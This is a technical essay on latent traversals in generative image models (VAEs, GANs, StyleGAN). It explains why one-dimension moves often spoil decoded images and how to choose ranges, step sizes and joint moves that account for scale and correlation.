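# Why moving one latent dimension at a time often spoils a decoder's images, and how to explain latent factors instead

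## Decoders, latent dimensions and how a traversal is made

A decoder is a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Each number is one latent dimension. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, define a representation of this kind as a numerical summary of data that encodes meaningful features. In their ideal model, changing the number for style would change an image's style but not its content. Someone who wants to know what a particular dimension does can hold the other numbers fixed, change that one in steps, and look at the resulting images. This row of images is called a latent traversal.

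Traversals often give disappointing results. Suppose a decoder generates faces from ten numbers. Adding 3 to the first number might turn the head and keep the person recognisable, while adding 3 to the fourth makes no visible difference and adding 3 to the seventh gives a grey smear with part of an eye in it. The steps are the same size, so step size alone does not predict the result. The result depends largely on which codes the decoder received in training, and those depend on the kind of model it belongs to.

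### Where the codes come from

A plain autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image to a code, and a decoder, which maps the code back to an image. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce the difference between the original and the reconstruction. This objective doesn't constrain where the codes lie, so one dimension might run from −0.1 to 0.1 and another from −400 to 400, with large empty regions between groups of codes.

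Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which adds a pull towards a known distribution. For each image the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every dimension $j$, and the decoder receives a random draw, $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$, where $\varepsilon_j$ is standard normal noise. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation between dimensions:

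$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right)$$

A dimension adds nothing to this penalty if its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1 for every image. The decoder then receives pure noise in that position and reconstructs best if its output does not depend on that noise. This is one reason a traversal can produce a row of images in which nothing changes. When it happens across much of the code, it is called posterior collapse. Jimenez-Navarro, Guerrero-Viu and Masia (2025), in *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing*, rewrote the penalty in their VAE to prevent this, so that all six dimensions would carry a similar amount of information.

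The pull towards the normal distribution is weaker in practice than the formula suggests. The essay *Generative modelling in latent space* points out that the autoencoders behind current image generators usually scale the KL term down by several orders of magnitude, so it only suppresses outliers and roughly limits the scale of the codes. Even in VAEs with the full penalty, the codes taken together rarely form a true normal distribution. The essay also explains that older VAEs compressed an image into a single list of numbers, whereas a modern encoder might turn a 256×256 colour image into a 32×32 grid with 8 numbers at each position. These 8,192 numbers behave much like pixels, so moving one would probably alter a small patch of the picture. Traversals therefore make most sense for compact codes.

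A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has no encoder. Its decoder, called the generator, takes random numbers as input. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) observed that this objective does not restrict how the generator uses its random input, so a single dimension of that input need not correspond to any feature of the image.

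In StyleGAN, NVIDIA's face generator, the decoder consists of an eight-layer mapping network, which turns a code in the input space Z into a code in an intermediate space W, and a synthesis network, which turns the W code into an image (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*). Both spaces have 512 dimensions. Each number in a Z code is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (*Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models*, 2021). The distribution in W results from how the mapping network transforms Z codes, and nobody specifies it directly.

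The extra space helps when, for example, a training set of faces has no long-haired men. Any code in Z may be sampled, so every code has to produce a plausible face, and the mapping from Z to hair length and masculinity must bend around the missing combination. W doesn't have to follow a prescribed distribution, so it can leave out that combination and represent the two properties along straighter lines.

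None of these training procedures ties a property to an axis. Moran and Aragam show the difficulty in the simplest case, a linear model in which the data $x$ equal $Bz$ plus noise and $z$ is standard normal. Rotating $z$ and applying the opposite rotation to $B$ leaves the fit unchanged, because rotation does not change a standard normal distribution. Head angle might therefore lie on one dimension or be spread over five, and we cannot tell which from the data alone.

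### The procedure and its four choices

Write $z$ for the starting code and $e_j$ for a list with 1 in position $j$ and 0 everywhere else. A traversal of dimension $j$ computes

$$z' = z + t\,e_j$$

for a series of values of $t$, decodes each $z'$, and sets the images side by side. If the starting code is (0.4, −1.2, 0.7) and $j$ is 2, then $t = 1.5$ gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.7). Whoever makes the row has to choose the starting code, the dimension, the range of $t$ and the number of steps.

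The starting code is usually the encoding of a real image, but it can also be the zero code or a random draw, which is the natural option for a GAN. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues use both of the common options for a VAE, an encoded image and the zero code. Their model encodes the look of a material, and its zero code decodes to a slightly glossy grey. They use traversals from the zero code, which they call prior traversals, to label the six dimensions as one of lightness, two of hue, two of lighting direction and one of gloss. Their posterior traversals start from an encoded photograph and show how the same dimensions change that particular object. A dimension can have different effects from different starting codes, which is a good reason to make several rows.

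The choice of dimension matters little to someone who plans to traverse them all, but published figures may show only a selection. For lack of space, Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, showed only the six most sensitive of each model's ten dimensions. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) likewise presents some of the more meaningful traversals found across all its models. Both papers disclose the selection, but anyone who learns from such figures what a traversal normally looks like will expect too much from their own.

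Papers differ most in the range they use. A range of −3 to 3 is common for VAEs because it contains 99.7% of a standard normal distribution. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) goes from −2.5 to 2.5 in equal steps. These numbers are often the values the dimension is set to, whereas $t$ in the formula is an amount added to it. If the dimension is already at 2, setting it to 3 moves it by 1, while adding 3 takes it to 5. A fixed range also assumes that all dimensions have about the same scale, which is often untrue of trained models.

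The number of steps changes the spacing between images but not where the row ends. Seven images from −3 to 3 are 1 apart. With three, a viewer would see only the ends and the middle, and could miss where the picture starts to fail.

### How the traversal became a standard figure

In the InfoGAN paper, Chen and colleagues credit an earlier model, DC-IGN, with the method of varying one factor at a time, but their own paper did much to standardize the format. They wanted to know whether changing one code would change the image in only one way. In their figures, one code varies from left to right while the other codes and the noise stay fixed, and each row starts from a different random sample. On handwritten digits, one code controlled rotation and another controlled width.

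Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) brought the format to VAEs in *β-VAE*. Their model multiplies the KL penalty by a number β greater than 1. This is meant to disentangle the code, so that each dimension responds to one factor of variation and hardly to the others. They compared its traversals with those of an ordinary VAE and of InfoGAN on the same kinds of images. In traversals of celebrity faces from −3 to 3, the β-VAE row for head angle showed little other change, while the ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion, glasses and gender. There was no general way to measure disentanglement at the time. Higgins and colleagues proposed a score of their own, but they relied on the pictures for much of their argument.

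They also reported that a larger β can remove fine detail from every reconstruction. Blur in a traversal row may therefore come from the model rather than the step. Decoding the unchanged starting code shows how much blur was already there.

Latent traversals are still in use, and *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) calls them "a widely used alternative" for judging disentanglement. Ganguli and colleagues encode a simulated galaxy image, adjust one dimension in increments and decode each version. The dimensions that their method had tied to galaxy radius and to two components of distortion changed those properties. The remaining dimensions, which had little left to encode, produced no noticeable change. Even with images as simple as the white shapes on a black background in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*,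 some dimensions did nothing visible, some changed one property cleanly and some changed several at once.

### The cloud of codes

The VAE penalty may explain the dead row. The broken row is easier to understand with a picture of the codes. Suppose we plot ten thousand codes that a decoder received in training as points, using the same two dimensions of each code. The way the points spread out shows the latent distribution in those two dimensions. The full distribution has as many dimensions as the code.

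Suppose the cloud is centred on zero, with a spread (standard deviation) of 2 across and 0.5 up. A step of 3 across from the centre covers one and a half spreads and lands among other points. The same step upwards covers six spreads and lands where there are almost no points. If the cloud is tilted, so that codes with a high first number tend to have a high second number too, the two dimensions are correlated. A code can then fall outside the cloud even though each of its numbers is ordinary. With a strong tilt, for example, the point 2 to the right and 0.5 down has almost no neighbours. A code is off-distribution when it lies in a region where the latent distribution has almost no probability. Many papers call this "off the manifold".

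Training corrects a decoder's errors only on the codes it receives, so it doesn't correct the images for codes that never come up. The decoder still outputs an image for such a code, because it computes one from any list of numbers of the right length. That image may be a reasonable extension of the images for nearby codes, or it may be incoherent.

Studies of such damage rely on two measures. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of reference images, using features from an image-recognition network; lower is better. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* and found that it rose steadily as they added more noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to images. LPIPS measures the distance between two individual images, also using a network's features, with weights fitted to human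 judgements of similarity. FID needs many images (Karras and colleagues used 50,000), so it cannot assess a single row of seven images, but LPIPS can compare each image in the row with the next.

Karras and colleagues warn that W may contain regions to which no Z code maps, even between two codes that do come from Z, and that the generator renders such regions badly. To check for them, they used an LPIPS-type distance to measure how sharply the image changes under a tiny movement along a straight line between two codes. In W, the average was 234.0 over whole lines but 195.9 at their ends, where the codes come from Z. For a traditional generator, whose only latent space is Z, the two averages were nearly equal, at 412.0 and 415.3. Unmapped regions in W would produce this pattern, although a sharper change midway does not prove that the images there were broken.

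Moving one dimension at a time is less likely to spoil images in Z, StyleGAN's input space. A typical input already has one or two of its 512 numbers above 3 or below −3 by chance, so moving a single number that far hardly makes the code unusual.

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues provide more direct evidence that decoders fail on unfamiliar input. Their decoder takes a map of the object's surface alongside the code. Given maps of a monster, a cat and a chair, none of them in the training set, it handled shadows and fine detail poorly and added artefacts. The unfamiliar input was the map, so the result applies to latent codes only by analogy.

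Unfamiliar codes do not always give bad images, though. Chen and colleagues trained InfoGAN with its rotation and width codes between −1 and 1, then plotted images for codes from −2 to 2. Half of that range lay outside the training range, but the images were still meaningful digits.

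## Step size: measuring the scale of each dimension before moving it

Suppose dimension A of a code has a spread of 4 and dimension B has a spread of 0.1. A step of 2 is half the spread of A but 20 times the spread of B. If B is even roughly normal, the decoder never received a value that extreme in training.

The scale of a dimension can mean either its spread or its sensitivity, which is how much the decoded image changes per unit of movement. Neither determines the other. The table uses invented numbers, and its last column assumes that the image change stays proportional to the step, which would not hold for any real decoder over 20 spreads.

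| Dimension | Spread | Image change per unit | Image change per spread | Step of 2, in spreads | Image change for a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| B | 0.1 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| C | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 2 | 0.008 |

A and B affect this decoder's normal images equally and differ only in their units. C has an ordinary spread but almost no effect. With a step of 2 for all three, the images in A's row would change mildly, those in B's row would probably break up, and those in C's row would look the same.

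### Where unequal spread comes from

In a plain autoencoder, unequal spread costs nothing. The decoder's first layer multiplies each latent number $z_j$ by a column of weights $w_j$ and adds up the results. Now multiply $z_j$ by some constant $c$ in the encoder's last layer, and divide the matching weights by $c$:

$$\frac{w_j}{c}\,(c\,z_j)=w_j z_j$$

Everything after the first layer is unchanged, so the images and the reconstruction error are too. With $c=0.01$, a dimension's spread falls from 4 to 0.04, and the decoder becomes 100 times as sensitive to it. Many training set-ups penalise large weights, which favours some values of $c$ over others, but not necessarily those that make the spreads equal.

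The same argument suggests measuring steps in multiples of the dimension's spread. A step of half the spread is 2 before this change and 0.02 after it, and it gives exactly the same image in both cases. A fixed step of 2, however, gives after the change the image that a step of 200 gave before. Measuring steps in spreads therefore removes the effect of an arbitrary choice of units, so the images depend only on what the network has learned.

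A small spread may explain some reports of fragile codes. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) added a decoder to encoders that had learned prediction tasks. When an encoder had learned only one task, even a slight change in any dimension degraded the image. If the dimension's spread was small, that change may have been many times larger than the spread. But the images from these encoders were blurry even without the change, so the codes may instead have lacked information the decoder needed.

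The KL penalty keeps a VAE from changing its units so freely, but the VAE can leave dimensions nearly unused instead, and here the spread alone is misleading. Because the decoder receives noisy draws, their variance over the dataset has two parts, one from the encoder's means $\mu_j$ and one from its standard deviations $\sigma_j$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_j)=\mathrm{Var}(\mu_j)+\mathrm{average}(\sigma_j^2)$$

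A well-used dimension might get 0.99 of its spread from the first part and 0.01 from the second, while an unused one might get 0 and 1. Both have a total spread of 1, but the variance of the means distinguishes them because the means carry the information about the image.

In *Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured a dimension's activity by that variance and counted the dimension as active if the variance exceeded 0.01. They trained a standard VAE with 32 dimensions on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. When they didn't increase the KL penalty gradually during training, the model ended up with 2 very active dimensions, and the other 30 had largely collapsed. Standard VAEs with 8, 16 and 64 dimensions kept 5, 7 and 4 active, so adding dimensions didn't help much. The dataset mattered too, since the 32-dimensional model had at least five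 visibly active dimensions when trained on MNIST digits.

They then swept each dimension from −10 to 10 in 100 images, with all the others at zero. Along an active dimension, the characters changed with the value. Along a collapsed one, the images looked like unrelated random samples, because the decoder, a PixelCNN, draws an image pixel by pixel with some randomness at each pixel. With such a decoder, variety along a row is no evidence that the dimension does anything. Decoding the same code several times shows how much the images vary by chance. The sweep served to find active dimensions, but it would be a poor way to judge image quality, because about 70 of the 100 images come from values below −3 or above 3, which are rare under a standard normal distribution.

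Tu and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by moving all 32 numbers at once, from zero towards random points at distance 10. The characters changed visibly along almost every path. When they repeated the test with the two active dimensions held at zero, the change became random again.

### How fast the image changes

Sensitivity comes from the decoder's Jacobian $J$ at a given code. Column $j$ of this matrix holds the change in every pixel per small change in dimension $j$. A small step $v$ changes the image by about $Jv$, and the squared size of that change is

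$$\lVert Jv\rVert^2=v^\top H v,\qquad H=J^\top J$$

The $j$-th diagonal entry of $H$ is the squared sensitivity of dimension $j$. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the squared sensitivity along its eigenvector. The image changes fastest along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and slowest along the one with the smallest.

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and Its Applications*, computed $H$ for seven kinds of GAN, at 100 to 1,000 random codes for each. They used the network features that LPIPS compares instead of raw pixels. The eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Since an eigenvalue is a squared rate, the features change roughly 300 to 100,000 times as fast along the strongest direction as along the weakest. In BigGAN, which generates images of a thousand kinds of object, 10 of the 256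 directions accounted for 99% of the eigenvalue total. Shuffling the weights within each layer made the eigenvalues more even, so training seems to produce much of the unevenness.

Many of these GANs take inputs from a normal distribution with the same spread in every dimension, yet some directions transform the image while others barely change it. Dividing each input by its spread would not correct this difference.

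This inequality is hard to see from random directions. Each one contains a little of every eigenvector, so its squared sensitivity is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues. If one of 100 eigenvalues is 10,000 and the other 99 are 0.01, the expected squared sensitivity of a random direction is about 100, and hardly any random direction comes near 0.01. Wang and Ponce show that in $n$ dimensions the variance of squared sensitivity over random directions is $2/(n+2)$ times the variance among the eigenvalues. For BigGAN's 256 dimensions, that ratio is less than a hundredth. They suggest this is why so few people had remarked on the inequality.

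They also tested whether people could see the changes. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 185 participants looked at images from four GANs, each altered by moving along one direction. Only 48.5% reported any change along the ten weakest directions, compared with 93.5% along the ten strongest, even though the steps along the strongest were 5 to 10 times smaller. For random directions at right angles to the 15 strongest, 89.8% reported a change.

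The eigenvalues measure sensitivity along eigenvectors, but an ordinary traversal moves a single latent dimension, which usually mixes many eigenvectors. If it mixes them thoroughly, it behaves like a random direction, and its sensitivity will be much closer to the average than the eigenvalues suggest. How much single dimensions differ in sensitivity depends on the network. BigBiGAN, another of the models, splits its 120 inputs into six groups of 20 and feeds them into different parts of the generator. Its eigenvalues fall in steps, which Wang and Ponce attribute to this split, so whole groups of its dimensions probably differ in sensitivity.

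To measure the sensitivity of one dimension, we can decode the code twice, with the dimension moved slightly up and slightly down, and divide the difference between the images by the distance between the codes. A tenth of a spread in each direction is a reasonable start. Pixel differences are usually good enough. In three GANs, Wang and Ponce found correlations of 0.94 to 0.99 between the matrices they got from LPIPS and those from pixel error and another similarity measure. One starting code may not be enough, so an average over several dozen is safer. When Wang and Ponce tested how well the eigenvectors at one code predicted the pattern of fast and slow change at another, the average correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.93 in BigGAN, but only 0.62 to 0.73 in the Z spaces of the StyleGAN models.

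Wang and Ponce recommend smaller steps where the image changes faster, and they used this rule to speed up automatic searches for images that excite a chosen unit in a recognition network. For a traversal, the rule needs a limit. One spread of dimension A in the table changes the image by 4. To get the same change from C, we would have to move it by 1,000, which is 1,000 of its spreads. The image might well change at that distance, but we would learn little about what C does in normal use. We can use sensitivity to decide how closely to space the images and spread to decide where the row should end. "Nearly unused" is the right label for a dimension that does nothing within its normal range.

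### Changing the length of the whole code

Chang, Cha and Ye (2026), in *Hyperspherical Autoencoder for High-Fidelity Image Reconstruction and Generation*, measured how image quality depends on the magnitude of a code. Their encoder turns an image into a 16×16 grid with a list of 1,024 numbers at each position. They rescaled every list to the same length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and decoded the result. Reconstructions of a photograph kept their content and most of their quality at lengths of 8, 10, 16 and 20.

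Changing the length damaged images from a generative model's codes more than it damaged reconstructions. Their FID was 7.36 at length 8 and reached its best value, 2.65, at 14. At 8 and 10 the images had broken structure and tearing, and at 18 and 20 they lost texture and became blurry. It is unclear why the reconstructions held up better. The generated codes may already have been slightly unusual, which would leave less room for further error. The two tests also differ in method, since Chang and colleagues judged the reconstructions by eye.

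This experiment multiplies all 1,024 numbers by the same factor, so the proportions between them never change. It does not test what happens when one dimension moves and the rest stay fixed.

In a companion test, Chang and colleagues scaled each list to length 1, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number, restored the original length and decoded the result. This ruined the image, and they conclude that the decoder depends far more on a code's direction than on its length. They describe the noise as minimal, but it was large at this scale. In a list of 1,024 numbers with length 1, a typical number is about 0.03, so the noise was about three times as large as the numbers it was added to. By that arithmetic, it turned the code's direction by about 70 degrees. Their conclusion about direction and length may still be right.

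### Rules for the range

After encoding a few thousand images, or drawing a few thousand random inputs for a GAN, we can compute the mean, spread and percentiles of every dimension in seconds. Basing the steps on different statistics produces quite different rows of images. For example, a dimension might have a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.1 over 10,000 codes that are roughly normal except for one stray code at 2.

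| Rule | Range | Ends of the row, in spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −3 to 3 | −30 and 30 |
| Observed minimum to maximum | about −0.4 to 2 | −4 and 20 |
| 1st to 99th percentile | −0.23 to 0.23 | −2.3 and 2.3 |
| Mean plus or minus two spreads | −0.2 to 0.2 | −2 and 2 |

**Fixed ranges** are easy to compare across papers and are sound when the model's design guarantees the scale. *Quasi Monte Carlo methods enable extremely low-dimensional deep generative models* (2026) confines its two-dimensional codes to a unit square, so a traversal can cover every possible value. The images mostly changed smoothly, with abrupt changes at what looked like boundaries between classes. A GAN's normally distributed inputs also justify a fixed range. In other models, the range can be arbitrary. For example, *Controllable Semantic Image Inpainting* (2018) spaced its values evenly from −6 to 6. It also found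 that some factors showed up in only one direction from the starting code, so it's worth plotting both sides of every dimension.

**The observed minimum and maximum** give each dimension its own range. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) used them to help a person judge whether a classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue. On photographs of lemons, one dimension ran from −3.75 to 3.64 and controlled zoom. However, a single odd image can set either end of the range, and the range widens as the dataset grows. For a normal distribution, the largest of 128 values is typically about 2.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9.

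The formula in that paper adds a number between the minimum and the maximum to the encoded value, although the figure's caption describes setting the dimension to those values. Under the formula, an image with an encoded value of 3 could end up at 6.64, far outside the range of the data.

*Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* describes replacing a fixed range of −3 to 3 with 1.5 times the minimum and maximum over a batch of 128 images, because some dimensions of its VAEs had a standard deviation much less than 1. For a normally distributed dimension, the new range reaches about 3.9 standard deviations, which is not especially cautious. The rule also assumes that the observed range includes zero. For example, a dimension running from 5 to 7 would be varied from 7.5 to 10.5, a range that contains no ordinary codes.

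It is also unclear whether the fixed range was a problem for these models. The paper's normality tests used the encoder's means, and the small standard deviations it reports may also be those of the means. In a nearly unused VAE dimension, the means vary little, but during training the decoder receives noisy samples with a standard deviation close to 1. The decoder would then have been trained on values between −3 and 3, and the row of images would show no change under either rule.

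**Percentiles** are a good default because they ignore a few stray codes and adapt to lopsided distributions. **Multiples of the spread** are easier to explain and to compare between dimensions, but they assume a roughly symmetrical distribution with a single peak. If half the codes lie near −5 and half near 5, the mean is 0 and the spread is about 5, so the middle image in a row centred on the mean is decoded from a value far from any of the codes. Percentiles don't solve this problem, so it helps to check a histogram of each dimension first.

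These rules for setting the ends of the range all treat each dimension separately. When dimensions are correlated, a dimension's spread with the others held fixed (its conditional spread) is smaller than its overall spread. Dividing each dimension by its overall spread corrects only for scale, while full whitening would also remove the correlations.

### The encoder's uncertainty is a different quantity

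In papers on VAEs, σ is usually the standard deviation that the encoder outputs for one image, which describes how precisely the encoder places that image along a dimension. People also use σ for the spread over all images, so a range such as "plus or minus 3σ" is ambiguous.

Samaddar, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Flow Matching Using Latent Variables*, use the encoder's σ. Their system feeds a VAE-style code into a flow matching model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. On handwritten digits, they moved every second dimension of a 20-dimensional code within $\mu\pm5\sigma$, using the encoded image's own μ and σ, and kept the noise fixed. Most dimensions changed the style of the digit, a 3, but a few turned it into other digits. *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models* (2022) moves each dimension from −2.5σ to 2.5σ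 around the mean for one encoded example, probably also using the encoder's σ.

The choice matters most for the dimensions that carry the most information, because their encoder σ is smallest. Suppose a well-used dimension has a spread of 1 and an encoder σ of 0.05. The range $\mu\pm5\sigma$ then extends only 0.25 on either side of $\mu$, a quarter of the spread, and the row may show so little change that the dimension seems unimportant. An unused dimension has an encoder σ of about 1, so the same rule moves it by about 5 in each direction.

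A range based on the encoder's σ shows only what changes close to one image. Samaddar and colleagues used such a range to check whether nearby codes still give valid output. They trained a second model on simulated maps of pressure and permeability in a porous material, where the output has to satisfy a known equation. Over a grid of codes within 5σ, the median error in that equation was 3.47, compared with 3.18 for the model's ordinary samples, so moving within this range did little damage. The number of spreads this range covered would depend on how precise the encoder was, so the result doesn't show that output stays valid along a row that crosses the whole distribution.

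### Spacing, and the missing comparison

Even with good end points, equal steps may not produce equal visible changes. The closest evidence comes from concept sliders, which strengthen or weaken a named property, such as smiling, in images from a diffusion model (a model that generates images by removing noise). *FreeSliders* (2025) found that different concepts work at different strengths, so a range of −3 to 3 can miss the useful strengths entirely, and that equal steps in strength often give uneven progress. It measures how strongly each image shows the concept, finds where that score stops rising, and respaces the steps. Because a degraded image can still score high, it also limits how far the edited image may depart from the original.

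Something similar is possible for a latent dimension without naming a concept. We could decode perhaps 50 closely spaced codes between the chosen ends, add up the differences between consecutive images, and pick seven codes that divide the total evenly. The spread still sets the ends, but the codes are closer together where the decoder is more sensitive. The figure should then show each code's value under its image, since readers would otherwise assume that evenly spaced images come from evenly spaced codes.

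No published experiment seems to compare the quality of images produced by fixed steps with those produced by steps rescaled to each dimension's spread. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* changed its rule for the range but did not report results under both rules. *Trained Latent Space Navigation to Prevent Lack of Photorealism in Generated Images* (2023) varied the overall length of steps through the latent space of StyleGAN2 models, but not their relative size in different dimensions. It found that small steps needed many iterations, while large ones could easily leave the region the model had learned.

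The missing experiment would take little compute. It needs one decoder whose latent dimensions have unequal spreads, the same few thousand starting codes for both rules, and a measure such as FID at each position along the row. The average image change should also be the same under both rules, because a rule that barely moves the code will always appear to do little damage. The rescaling argument shows that fixed steps depend on arbitrary units, and simple arithmetic shows how far outside the data they can land, but no one has measured how much of the damage in real traversals comes from unequal scale.

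## Correlated dimensions: why rescaling each one is not enough

A step that is normal for one dimension can still produce a code unlike any the decoder was trained on. For example, a face decoder might have two latent dimensions with a correlation of 0.95, each already rescaled to a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. Setting the first number to 2 is not extreme by itself, since about 5% of codes have a first number above 2 or below −2. But if the second number stays at 0, the result is the code (2, 0), whereas real codes with a first number near 2 usually have a second number between 1.3 and 2.5.

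Since rescaling leaves the correlation unchanged, we need a measure of distance that takes the tilt of the cloud into account.

### The distance of a single step

Write $m$ for the mean of the latent distribution and $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix, which has the squared spreads on its diagonal and the covariance of dimensions $j$ and $k$ in row $j$, column $k$. The Mahalanobis distance of a code $z$ from the mean is

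$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}$$

With a single dimension, this is just the number of spreads between the code and the mean. Now start at the mean and move only dimension $j$, by an amount $d$. Then $z-m=d\,e_j$, and the product picks out one entry of the inverse matrix:

$$D=d\sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}$$

If the distribution is normal, the density at a code is proportional to $\exp(-D^2/2)$. With every other dimension at its mean, the density along dimension $j$ is therefore proportional to $\exp\left(-\tfrac12(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}\,d^2\right)$. That is a normal curve with standard deviation

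$$s_{j\mid\text{rest}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}}}$$

This is the conditional spread of dimension $j$. The distance of the step is $d/s_{j\mid\text{rest}}$, so it is the step measured in conditional spreads.

For two dimensions with spread 1 and correlation $\rho$, the entry $(\Sigma^{-1})_{jj}$ equals $1/(1-\rho^2)$. At $\rho=0.95$ it is about 10.26, so the conditional spread is about 0.31 and a step of 2 has a distance of about 6.4. In a two-dimensional normal distribution, the share of codes farther out than $D$ is $\exp(-D^2/2)$, which is 14% for a distance of 2 and roughly one code in 800 million for a distance of 6.4.

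| Correlation | Conditional spread | Distance of a step of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 6.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 14.2 |

Between two dimensions, a correlation below about 0.5 hardly matters. With more dimensions, weak correlations can add up. Suppose dimension 1 has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten others, which are uncorrelated among themselves. Together, the ten predict 10 × 0.3², or 90%, of the variance of dimension 1, so its conditional spread is only about 0.32. A table of pairwise correlations would not show this, so it is safer to compute the inverse matrix.

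Most traversals start from an encoded image instead of the mean. For any code, the squared distance splits into two parts:

$$D^2=D^2_{\text{rest}}+\left(\frac{r_j}{s_{j\mid\text{rest}}}\right)^2$$

The first part depends only on the other dimensions, which stay fixed during the row. In the second, $r_j$ is the gap between dimension $j$ and the value the others predict for it. If the starting code is (1, 1.5), the prediction for the first number is 0.95 × 1.5, about 1.43, and two conditional spreads on either side give a range from 0.80 to 2.05. The first number can therefore rise by about 1 but fall by only 0.2. Another image would need a different range, which is a good reason not to use one fixed range per dimension when correlations are strong.

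In a 100-dimensional normal distribution, a typical code lies about 10 from the mean, so a total distance of 6.4 would not be unusually large. But a single dimension 6.4 conditional spreads from its predicted value would still be very unusual, which makes this gap the one to check. $\Sigma$ also has to be estimated from many more codes than there are dimensions. With too few, the conditional spreads come out too small, and with fewer codes than dimensions, $\Sigma$ has no inverse.

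For a VAE, $\Sigma$ should describe the noisy draws the decoder received during training. The encoder adds noise to each dimension independently, which weakens the correlations. If the means have a correlation of 0.95 but account for only 80% of each dimension's variance, the draws have a correlation of 0.76, and the conditional spread is 0.65 instead of 0.31. The decoder therefore trains on some mismatched combinations.

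### Moving the other dimensions as well

One way to keep the code ordinary is to take the other dimensions along. When dimension $j$ moves by $d$ from its mean, each other dimension $k$ moves to the average value it has at that point, which for a normal distribution is a shift of

$$d\,\frac{\Sigma_{kj}}{\Sigma_{jj}}$$

In the example, the second number moves by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The squared distance of the code (2, 1.9) is

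$$\frac{2^2-2\times0.95\times2\times1.9+1.9^2}{0.0975}=\frac{0.39}{0.0975}=4$$

so the distance is back to 2. In general, a joint move of this kind has a distance of $d$ divided by the ordinary spread, and no other code with the same value in dimension $j$ lies closer to the mean.

The drawback is that the row now shows what usually accompanies a larger value of dimension $j$, which may be much more than the dimension does alone. Suppose increasing the first number darkens a pair of glasses and increasing the second widens the jaw. In the joint row, the glasses darken while the jaw widens, and a viewer would naturally attribute both changes to the first number.

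*PCA-VAE* (2026) contains a real example of this. The model's dimensions are principal components, so each is a direction along which many features of the data vary together. Moving the tenth component one way often added sunglasses and a confident pose together with more masculine features. Moving it the other way removed the sunglasses, softened the expression and often made the face more feminine. The paper attributes this to which features occur together in the training photographs. That is plausible, but a row of pictures cannot rule out that the model itself linked the features.

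In the worst case, the joint move makes a dimension appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose the decoder ignores dimension 1, but dimension 1 is strongly correlated with another dimension that controls brightness. The joint row then goes from dark to light, while the isolated row correctly shows no change.

People who explain model predictions have argued about the same choice for years. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines it for Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. Calculating them requires a way to fill in the features whose values are treated as unknown. The interventional version breaks their connection with the known features, like an isolated move. The observational version gives them values that usually occur with those of the known features, like a joint move.

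Both versions had already drawn objections. The interventional version evaluates the model on "impossible data points", while the observational version can assign importance to a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show the second problem with a linear model that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. They left body mass index out of the model, but it was still important according to the observational values because it correlates with features in the model.

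Their answer is that the right version depends on the purpose, and they test this on two tasks. In the first, which used a model of loan defaults, each hypothetical applicant had up to ten features set to the average, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because changing a feature that the model doesn't use has no effect. In the second, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) draws the same distinction between learning about a model's mechanism and learning about associations in the data.

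The same reasoning applies to a latent traversal, although its output is an image and its inputs are numbers that a network learned. Isolated moves are needed to find out how one number affects the decoder's output, or to edit glasses without changing the jaw. They should stay within about two conditional spreads of the predicted value. To see what images with a high value look like, we need the joint move. It helps to plot both rows one above the other, because any change that appears only in the joint row comes from the other dimensions that moved. The caption has to identify each row.

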